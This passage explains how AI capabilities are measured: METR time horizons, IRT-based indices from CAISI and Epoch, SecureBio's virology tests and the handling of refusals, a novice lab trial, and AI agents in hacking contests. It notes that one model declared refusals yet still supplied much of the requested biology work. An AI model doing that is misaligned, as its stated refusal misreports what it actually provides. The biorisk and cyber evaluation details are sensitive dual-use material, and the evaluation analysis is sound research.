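The 80% horizon barely moves, which supports Naam, but the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not far from the pace on METR's chart. The 80% figures are less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the same pattern appeared with Opus 4.5, which did better on long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it, and the 50% horizon to someone who can run an agent several times and easily recognise a good result.

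The October figures also suggest that task length matters outside the benchmark. Between the two ranges, the odds of success fall by a little over a third each time task length doubles, close to the rate for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

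Witkin goes further than Naam in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. He objects to METR's small and unrepresentative group of human testers, and to its tasks, which he calls contrived. METR's own paper supports the second objection by listing ways its tasks differ from real ones. Software scores them all, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. The complaint about the testers mainly affects the length of the horizons, since the trend held up in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The complaint about the tasks is harder to answer, because more timing would not make them more like ordinary work.

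METR accepts much of this. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, let alone automate jobs. It expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has also found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks whether it passes. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not one long task.

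The companies' data can't replace METR's scale for comparing rivals. OpenAI's figures come from requests that its staff chose to give its agents, and Google's come from different staff making different requests, so the gap between 16 and 9 minutes is weak evidence of whose model is better. A tester could combine both approaches by taking a sample of real requests from several companies, timing people who know the work, and running every company's models on the whole sample. The companies would have to give an outsider and their competitors' models access to some of their unpublished research.

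## Combining many tests into one score

METR can put models on one scale because it runs them all on the same tasks and knows roughly how long each task takes a person. Testers who want to combine tests of hacking, science and mathematics rarely know how long the tasks take people, and the models they compare have usually taken different tests. Companies withdraw old models before new tests appear, and there is little point in giving the newest models tests they would all pass. When Ho and colleagues collected results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they found 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a complete table.

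Averaging each model's available scores would favor models that were tested on the easiest benchmarks. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. A rival tested only on the practice AIME could have a much higher average while being worse at mathematics.

### Item response theory

Examiners had the same problem with students who sat different papers, and they solved it with item response theory (IRT). This is a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together, from right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, each AI model has one number for ability and each task has one number for difficulty:

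p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model succeeds. When ability equals difficulty, p is 50%. The formula is the logistic function of θ − δ, so the natural logarithm of the odds of success is θ − δ. One extra unit of ability therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on every task.

METR's curve has the same shape, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, while IRT estimates difficulty from the models' results. IRT estimates the models' abilities at the same time, by finding the ability and difficulty values that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

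This can compare two models that have no test in common. In an invented example, Alder has taken only test A and solved 80% of it, while Birch has taken only test B and solved 50%. A third model, Cedar, has taken both and solved 50% of A and 20% of B. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, Cedar's odds of solving a task are 1 to 1 on A and 1 to 4 on B, so moving from A to B divides a model's odds by four. Birch's odds are 1 to 1 on B, so they would be 4 to 1 on A, which is 80%. Alder and Birch are therefore equally able, although their scores differ by 30 points.

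The comparison depends entirely on Cedar. If Cedar had been trained on the answers to test A, A would look easier than it is and Alder's combined score would be too low. Real datasets have many models linking each pair of tests, so one contaminated model distorts the scores less.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter, uses the term "test-free measurement" for this ability to compare test-takers across different questions. It also discusses another property of the one-parameter formula, the sufficiency of total scores. If two models take the same tasks and solve the same number, they get the same ability estimate, whichever tasks they solved. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that the pattern of passes and failures can still be informative. A model that fails easy tasks and passes much harder ones is behaving oddly, even if its total is ordinary. A tester who sees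 this could check whether the model refused the easy tasks or a tool broke.

Knowing each task's difficulty also lets testers run fewer tasks, because those far too easy or too hard for a model reveal little about it. The same post cites a 2025 study by Kipnis and colleagues that cut six benchmarks from 28,632 questions to less than 3% of that number. CAISI similarly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the tasks in a hacking benchmark and used IRT to estimate a score of 32% for the whole set.

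### CAISI's scale and what 460 points mean

CAISI fits the one-parameter formula to results on individual tasks. It chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, on which a 400-point rise multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

In May 2026 CAISI put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each with a 95% interval of 28 points either way. The gap of 460 points gives an odds ratio of

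10^(460/400) ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's should be about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance of success. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should almost never fail. Assuming the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds ratio is between 11 and 18.

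CAISI's own benchmark percentages seem to contradict this. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking benchmark and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, an odds ratio of only 5.2. The ratio is 4.5 on PortBench, the program-translation test, 2.7 on the GPQA Diamond science questions and 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified.

These ratios are smaller mainly because each benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. The table shows an invented benchmark on which GPT-5.5's odds are 14 times V4 Pro's on every task.

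| Tasks | V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 solves |
|---|---|---|
| Easy third | 99% | 99.9% |
| Middle third | 50% | 93% |
| Hard third | 1% | 12% |
| Whole benchmark | 50% | 69% |

The odds ratio for the whole benchmark is only 2.2. Both models solve nearly all the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so two-thirds of the benchmark barely separates them. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test with questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences in ability, but only within a narrow range. Spreading the questions over more levels of difficulty widens that range but leaves few at each level, so the result is noisier.

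A mix of task difficulties can therefore explain the small ratios even if CAISI's figure is correct, but it doesn't prove that 14 is right for every kind of task. GPT-5.5's advantage might be larger in hacking than in science, and a single gap of 460 points would then fit neither. Telling these explanations apart requires results for each task. Until those are available, the 14-to-1 figure is best read as an average across CAISI's tests, and it should not be applied to a benchmark's total score.

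### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI usually can't get results for individual tasks, because many benchmarks publish only a total. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks. The method comes from the "Rosetta Stone" paper by Ho and colleagues. Google DeepMind paid for that research, although Epoch AI's *Overview* says that Epoch has full rights over the index. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

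expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope α describes how quickly scores rise around that point. A benchmark with widely varying tasks has a shallow slope, so the formula allows for the effect that shrank the odds ratios above. Epoch gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

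| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Each CAISI point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, but the factor for an ECI point depends on the benchmark. Ten ECI points roughly double the odds on WeirdML and multiply them by about eight on ARC-AGI.

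The test results alone don't determine the scale, because adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the index, Epoch instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define the Celsius scale. These two models therefore have no uncertainty interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. If new results made GPT-5 look better, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change instead.

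Epoch once used least squares to find the best single value for each quantity. It now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values, and publishes the average with a 90% interval. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, so noisier benchmarks have less influence on the results.

### How uniform the index is

Epoch AI's 2026 documentation, *Included benchmarks*, lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch ran 13 of the benchmarks itself, including old and new versions of FrontierMath. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, and 14 rely on scores reported by developers. One of the outside entries is METR's time horizon, which accounts for part of the agreement between the index and METR's chart.

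Epoch adjusts the scores before combining them. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it rescales the results so that the 25% expected from random guessing becomes zero. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different reasoning settings or hosting companies, Epoch takes the highest. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it favors models tested in more ways, because each extra run is another chance of a high score.

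The index therefore applies one formula to results mostly gathered under varying conditions. Epoch controls the prompts and settings for fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks. Random differences between setups should partly cancel out over many tests, but a consistent advantage would not. If one company's models always ran in a better scaffold, the formula could not separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, and the company's ECI scores would be too high.

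The developers' own figures look like the weakest part of the index, since companies can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the index, but says its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce the problem because they report results whether good or bad. Most of the developer-reported tests are also old ones, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, which Epoch added to cover a wider range of difficulty. The latest models would score close to 100% on most of these, so the figures probably matter more for placing models from 2023 than for ranking today's best models.

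Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies tune models to the benchmarks they advertise. They calculated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported and once from benchmarks that none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the pace given in the paper, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about models in general, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for particular companies. Epoch says there is some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, in which case the index might understate how far those models are behind closed ones.

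Recalculating the index from Epoch's internal runs alone would give a stricter comparison, but it would leave out many models and most of the tests of agent work.

### SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index

SecureBio has applied Epoch's method to much more uniform data, because it tests every model in the same configuration. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines several benchmarks of abilities that matter for biological risk. These abilities range from helping with laboratory troubleshooting to writing code that operates laboratory machines, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

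Refusals make this score harder to interpret because they count against a model. Some newer models rank below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky biology questions. SecureBio argues that this doesn't change the upward trend, and a trend that rises despite more refusals is strong evidence that ability is growing. But, as with GDPx, a model may score lower only because its developer's safeguards are stricter.

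If SecureBio fitted IRT to individual questions, it could leave out the ones a model refused and estimate the model's ability from the rest, because IRT accounts for how hard the remaining questions are. This would work only if a model's refusals didn't depend on whether it knew the answer. Epoch's method can't do this because it starts from a benchmark's total score, which already counts refusals as zeros.

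### One number for many skills

All three indices assume that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The assumption still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on it explained 81% of the variation on average. But the errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An index with more coding tests would therefore favour Anthropic, and one with more image tests would favour Google.

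*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on LessWrong, replaces the single score with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. It finds that models have passed every group of people on the scientific axis while human experts still lead on fluid intelligence, a contrast that a single score would hide. But the existing data can't yet determine four scores as firmly as one. Four of the post's ten runs settled on a somewhat different solution, which shifted the forecast dates for models overtaking people by between a few months and several years.

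A single score is most misleading for specialised models, which Epoch warns may have a low ECI despite being very good in their own field. This matters for dangerous abilities, because the general index contains almost no hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index that adds 34 of them, as well as versions for mathematics and software. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall record would suggest. Epoch rescales each version to the general index, so comparing them can't show whether mathematics is improving faster than software.

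CAISI also fits a separate scale to the hacking results. GLM-5.2 scores close to GPT-5.2 on the overall scale but close to the newer Opus 4.6 on the hacking scale.

### Choosing and weighting the tests

CAISI gives equal weight to each subject, and to each benchmark within a subject. Its published results in May included three mathematics benchmarks but only one of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2. If the calculation used no other reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2 had a fifth of the total weight. V4 Pro scored 46% on it and GPT-5.5 scored 79%, so another choice of subjects could have narrowed the 460-point gap. The main results in CAISI's July report had no abstract-reasoning category. The combined score therefore depends on what the tester counts as a subject, even though equal weighting is easy to defend as a rule.

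Epoch doesn't set weights by subject. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. Epoch already enters FrontierMath's hardest tier separately from the rest. Ho and colleagues would prefer to use results on individual questions, which would remove this problem, but many benchmarks don't publish them.

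Ho and colleagues also dropped random groups of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the rate of progress. The median was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 they got from the full set, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The estimated pace of progress therefore doesn't depend much on any particular test. This check is weaker evidence about the ranking of two close rivals, where a few benchmarks that suit one of them could determine which comes out ahead.

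The spacing of the scale is another choice. Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ, and that the apparent speed-up in 2024 might be an artefact of measurement. The Rosetta Stone paper gives the objection some support. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the model predicted the scores about equally well. The data don't determine the curve's exact shape, so claims about which model is ahead are safer than claims that one jump was twice as big as another.

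### Scores that change and scores from few tests

Epoch calculates all the values together, so a new benchmark or model can change the score of an old model that nobody has retested. The set of tests changes quickly. An earlier edition of Epoch's documentation listed 41 benchmarks, and the later one listed 59. Scores are therefore comparable only within one edition of the index, and a regulator that wrote an ECI threshold into a rule would have to specify the edition.

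Many differences between scores are also smaller than the uncertainty in them. In one of Epoch AI's tables, o3 scores 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5) and o3-pro scores 147.5 (146.0 to 151.3), which gives almost no reason to rank one above the other. Epoch leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of a model's ability.

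CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute could run only a few cyber tests on Kimi K3 in July 2026 because of how its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, hosted the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) states that K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, the 41 browser-exploit tasks in ExploitBench, and that its interval is therefore wider than other models'. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Earlier that month, CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark. The 2.6-point difference between GLM-5.2's two scores is about a third of the gap between it and K3, and may be due to a change in the setup.

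The wider interval allows for luck on those 41 tasks, but not for the possibility that K3 is much better or worse at other kinds of hacking, because the formula assumes that one ability determines performance on all of them. The two institutes left one other result out of the score. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 got to step 11. This supports placing K3 above GLM-5.2, but it doesn't show how many points should separate them.

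## Ranking models against virologists

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) compares models with specialists in laboratory virology, whereas a combined index only ranks models against each other. Models and specialists answer the same questions, each of which describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

In *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio describes how it built the test. It recruited virologists who had at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged nearly six. Of these, 68 submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio also excluded material it judged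 too hazardous.

In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct one and no others, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the American AI company Reflection. Even good virologists therefore get low scores, and a modest difference in accuracy on individual statements can produce a large gap in scores. If errors were independent, someone who judged each of six statements correctly 78% of the time would get about 23% of such questions right, while someone with 90% accuracy per statement would get about 53%.

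### How the percentile works

An expert on one family of viruses may know little about another, so SecureBio gave each expert a set of questions in the fields they considered their strongest. It compares the model with each expert on the questions that expert was given. If a virologist gets 5 of 20 questions right and the model gets 9 of the same 20, the model has beaten that expert, even if it does badly on the rest of the test. The expert percentile is the share of experts the model beats.

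This is fairer than comparing a model's total score with the experts' average, because one expert's questions may be harder than another's. It also favours the experts, who answer only questions in their own fields while the model has to answer questions in all of them.

| | Score on VCT | Expert percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, on their own question sets | 22.1% on average | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75th |
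| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81st |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94th |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release checkpoint | 52.0% | 100th |

The first four rows are SecureBio's results from 2025. The last comes from April 2026, when SecureBio had a week's access to GPT-5.5 before its release, with OpenAI's biology filters switched off. GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every expert, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it had the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested.

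SecureBio's dashboard includes more than a dozen measures and tests every model with the same settings, which avoids the inconsistencies in developers' own VCT results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that Google and OpenAI used an early variant of the test, with slightly different questions, for their reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the reports on o3 and Claude Opus 4 gave no confidence intervals.

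### Above the 100th percentile

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both outscored every virologist, so they have the same percentile, as would a future model that answered every question correctly. Only the raw score still separates the strongest models. The percentile can still show whether a weaker or older model has caught up with specialists, which is useful for smaller open-weight models.

The raw score also has limits, because the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio found some cases where models consistently disagreed with it. If the key is wrong in any of those cases, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%, and nobody knows by how much. SecureBio thinks models do well partly because their training data combines the knowledge of many experts, whereas each virologist worked alone.

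A group of experts would therefore be harder to outscore. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $37,000 grant for SecureBio to measure how well groups do on VCT. If groups score much higher than individuals, a percentile among groups could distinguish between models that already outscore every individual expert.

The percentile also depends on how many questions each expert answered. On World Class Biology, its test of very rare knowledge, SecureBio put GPT-5.5 at the 100th percentile although one person did at least as well. That person answered only two questions in their field, far too few for a reliable comparison with the model.

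SecureBio released a revised VCT with 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions without images, three times each, with the same limit on output length. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, followed by Inkling with 55.5%. Reflection's own model, Beam, tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third at 52%, and experts scored 21.1%. GPT-5.5 took the older version with images, so these figures don't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than GPT-5.5.

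Reflection had an interest in how its own model, Beam, ranked, and the ranking depended heavily on the test. Beam came first on SecureBio's questions about dangerous human pathogens but eighth on both general molecular biology and World Class Biology. Reflection published all four results, though publishing just one could have made the company look either excellent or average, depending on which it chose.

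### What to do with refusals

Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 24 of the other 40 correctly. Its raw score is 24%, because each refusal counts as a wrong answer. Its refusal-corrected score leaves out the refusals, so it is 24 out of 40, or 60%.

The corrected score is right only if Alder would have done equally well on the questions it refused. It might have known none of those answers or all of them, so its true ability lies between 24% and 84%. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, the limits are

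lowest = (1 − r) × a

highest = (1 − r) × a + r

The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. If Birch answers everything and scores 50%, it ranks above Alder on the raw score but below it on the corrected score. Neither ranking shows which model knows more.

SecureBio faced this problem in April. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 64.7% on the human-pathogen test and refused almost nothing. Only two models had higher corrected scores: GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4, which refused more than 90%. If GPT-5.4's corrected score was only just above 64.7%, it could have scored anywhere from about 42% to 77% had it answered every question, so the test can't show which of the two OpenAI models knew more. For Opus 4 the range is more than 90 points wide, so its score is almost worthless as a measure of ability.

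Even a low refusal rate can change how models rank. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and had a corrected score of 57.2%, compared with 53.2% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. Counting refusals as wrong lowers GPT-5.4's score to about 48%, which puts it behind the GPT-5.5 checkpoint.

Part of the difference may come from the versions SecureBio tested. SecureBio notes that in its separate refusal test, GPT-5.4 had OpenAI's safety classifiers running and the GPT-5.5 checkpoint did not. If that was also true of the knowledge tests, the two models were tested under different conditions despite identical test settings. Filters can also change without notice. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal scores change from one day to the next.

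In agent tests, the checkpoint sometimes declined a task and offered a safer alternative, but then gave much of what the original task had asked for. On one task, it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points. Excluding all runs with refusals would therefore discard evidence of the model's ability.

The best remedy for refusals is to test a helpful-only version of the model. Without one, a tester can use the repeated runs, since a model may refuse a question in one run and answer it in another. Its accuracy on those questions gives some idea of how it would do on questions it always refuses. At a minimum, the tester should publish the raw score, the corrected score and the refusal rate together.

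### Agents against biologists

SecureBio also tests agents, because answering questions is different from doing the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and a group of biologists on practical tasks. One task was to design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. Another was to write code for a laboratory robot to do the joining. Both tasks use standard, published methods.

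The biologists had doctorates or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours for each task, were paid $200 per task and were not allowed to use AI. Each model attempted each task ten times in the same ReAct agent. The 12 experts who designed DNA scored 0.33 out of 1 on average, while the models scored between 0.70 and 1. The nine who programmed the robot averaged 0.20, and the models scored between 0.51 and 1.

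Liu and colleagues report that every model beat the median expert, but on the DNA task the median expert may have scored zero. The published average, standard error and percentiles fit a group in which seven experts scored zero, four scored about 0.75 and one got everything right. If so, a model needed only some partial credit to beat the median. In such a small group, a slight difference in score can also change the percentile sharply. Qwen3.5 scored 0.76 and reached the 92nd percentile, while Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75 and reached only the 58th. Claude Opus 4.6 also reached the 92nd, with a perfect score that excludes the attempts it refused, which were more than half of the total.

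The test format also favored the models. Biologists would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, not by writing a Python script. Liu and colleagues found coding errors in several of the biologists' submissions and suggest letting experts use their usual tools in future. The results are good evidence that the agents can do these tasks, but they don't reliably measure how far the agents surpass biologists.

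SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports a laboratory check of part of the result. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a real robot, and a human assistant passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. The assistant also set up the materials and told the model where they were, so the experiment tested the model's code, not its ability to run a laboratory.

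### Whether a high score means more risk

Ho and Berg (2025) argue in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, that VCT is much more informative than two other common biology tests because it covers practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. But they think such tests are better at ruling risk out than at establishing it, since a model that does badly probably adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous.

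Sceptics raise two objections that a written test can't resolve. Laboratory work needs manual skill learned through practice, and making a weapon needs equipment that is expensive and hard to buy unnoticed. Ho and Berg suspect that the first objection is somewhat overstated, since experts don't treat manual skill as the main obstacle. They also point out that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that nobody could rule it out.

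Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together model the production of a virus. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers and included o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on VCT.

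Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

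The trial is strong evidence against a very large benefit from those models, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial does show that a model can outscore nearly all virologists on VCT without making novices much more successful. One reason may be that virologists wrote VCT in technical language and included the relevant details, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Cai (2025) acknowledges on SecureBio's behalf, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that VCT also measures only single exchanges. In the trial, models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and both groups rated YouTube as more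 helpful than any single AI model.

In 2025, SecureBio anticipated the objection about novices, arguing that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can help a beginner until they get stuck and need an expert, and that VCT covers the problems that arise at that point. The trial offers little support for this argument as applied to mid-2025 models, since most participants did not finish even with such help. Better models or more practised users might change that, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

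VCT scores may be a better guide to how much a model helps people with laboratory training than to how much it helps novices, because trained people can describe a failed experiment properly and judge the advice. After about 22 hours of conversation with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints, SecureBio's specialists thought the models' caution probably limited how much they helped novices, but that experienced people might still get useful help with planning and choosing research directions. SecureBio also says its agent results don't show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

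Laboratory trials aren't a practical way to rank developers' models. Participants in this trial could switch freely between three companies' models, so it gives no result for any single company. Detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20% would take about 200 people per group, or roughly 800 people to compare three companies' models with a group without AI. Each person would need up to 156 hours in the laboratory, so no tester could repeat such a trial for every release. A more practical use of trials is to check occasionally whether models with higher VCT scores help people more.

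## Open hacking contests between AI agents and human teams

Testers don't always have to recruit experts to compare AI models with human hackers, because thousands of people already enter hacking contests in their spare time. Organisers hold hundreds of capture-the-flag contests a year, and since 2025 some have opened theirs to AI agents.

In the usual format, the organiser gives every team the same challenges at the same time, in fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Teams submit the hidden string, or flag, from each challenge to the contest's website, which checks it and awards points. The contest often lasts one to three days. The team with the most points wins, and if teams tie, the faster one ranks higher.

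The organiser normally writes new challenges, which avoids contamination, whereas CAISI's CTF-Archive benchmark reuses existing ones. Human teams also attempt the same challenges under the same time limit, which gives the tester a human comparison with little extra work. But each entrant chooses its own model, builds its own agent and decides how much to spend, so an open contest shows how far motivated people can get with AI and is not a uniform test.

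### The two contests of March 2025

Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, ran a contest called AI vs. Humans on 14–16 March 2025 with Hack The Box, which provides security training and contests. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that 403 teams registered, and that 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one of the 20 challenges. The AI teams entered seven autonomous agents, four of which each solved 19 challenges. The best of these, CAI (short for Cybersecurity AI and unrelated to the US testing centre CAISI), came 20th, one place ahead of Palisade's adapted version of Claude Code. The other two came 30th and 33rd.

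Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that about 12% of human teams solved all 20 challenges. If that is a share of the teams that solved at least one challenge, it comes to about 18 teams, or nearly all of the 19 that finished ahead of CAI. An agent that solved 19 challenges could hardly have placed higher, so the contest was too easy to separate the best agents by ability. Palisade had aimed for one of its own agents to solve about half the challenges, and had chosen only cryptography and reverse-engineering challenges that an agent could solve without contacting another machine.

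The agents did much worse a week later in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger Hack The Box contest whose 62 challenges were more varied. CAI solved 20 of them and came 859th among 8,129 teams. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. Their software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

CAI also placed low because it ran only briefly. Its developer, Alias Robotics, switched it off after three hours, when it was in 22nd place, according to the company's own account, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025). The human teams then had days to overtake it.

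Petrov and Volkov also used the Cyber Apocalypse results to calculate a time horizon with METR's method. They estimated that the agents had a 50% chance of solving a challenge that took the median participant about an hour. Hack The Box measures human time from when a participant first opens a challenge to when they submit the answer. This can include breaks and work on other challenges, so the hour may include less than an hour of actual work on the challenge.

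### Which human teams count

A placing can be turned into a percentile by calculating the share of teams that finished lower:

share below = (number of teams − place) / number of teams

CAI placed 20th in AI vs. Humans, ahead of 383 of the 403 registered teams (95%) and 138 of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge (87%). The table shows the same calculation for Cyber Apocalypse and for PicoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students in which Anthropic entered Claude.

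| Contest in March 2025 | Agent and place | Registered teams | Teams that solved something | Share below, all registered | Share below, teams that solved something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | CAI, 20th | 403 | 158 | 95% | 87% |
| Cyber Apocalypse | CAI, 859th | 8,129 | 3,994 | 89% | 78% |
| PicoCTF | Claude, 297th | 10,460 | 6,533 | 97% | 95% |

Both percentages are correct, but the first includes teams that signed up and never took part. The second leaves out teams that tried and failed, which makes the human field look stronger than it was. It would be better to count every team that attempted a challenge. These groups can differ greatly in size. In NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box contest held in November 2025, 1,337 human-only teams registered, 958 attempted a challenge and 441 solved at least one.

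These contests took whoever entered, so the human teams in them are not a sample of professional hackers. SecureBio, by contrast, recruited trained virologists. Claude's 95% in PicoCTF mostly compares it with students. In April 2025, Claude solved nothing in two much harder contests, PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for DEF CON. About 70% of the teams in PlaidCTF also solved nothing.

Companies can choose the human comparison group that makes their agent look best. The Israeli startup Tenzai claims that its agent outperformed 99% of 125,000 human competitors across six contests, according to OODA Loop. The agent used tailored models from OpenAI and Anthropic and cost $5,000. The claim is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 125,000 made a serious attempt.

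### Crowdsourced elicitation

Palisade invited outsiders mainly because a single tester may fail to bring out a model's full ability. Petrov and Volkov give two examples. Meta originally reported a 5% success rate on one type of software attack in its CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, and Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% with simple changes to the agent. On InterCode-CTF, a set of beginner challenges, other researchers raised the reported success rate for GPT-4o from 40% to 92% with five weeks of work.

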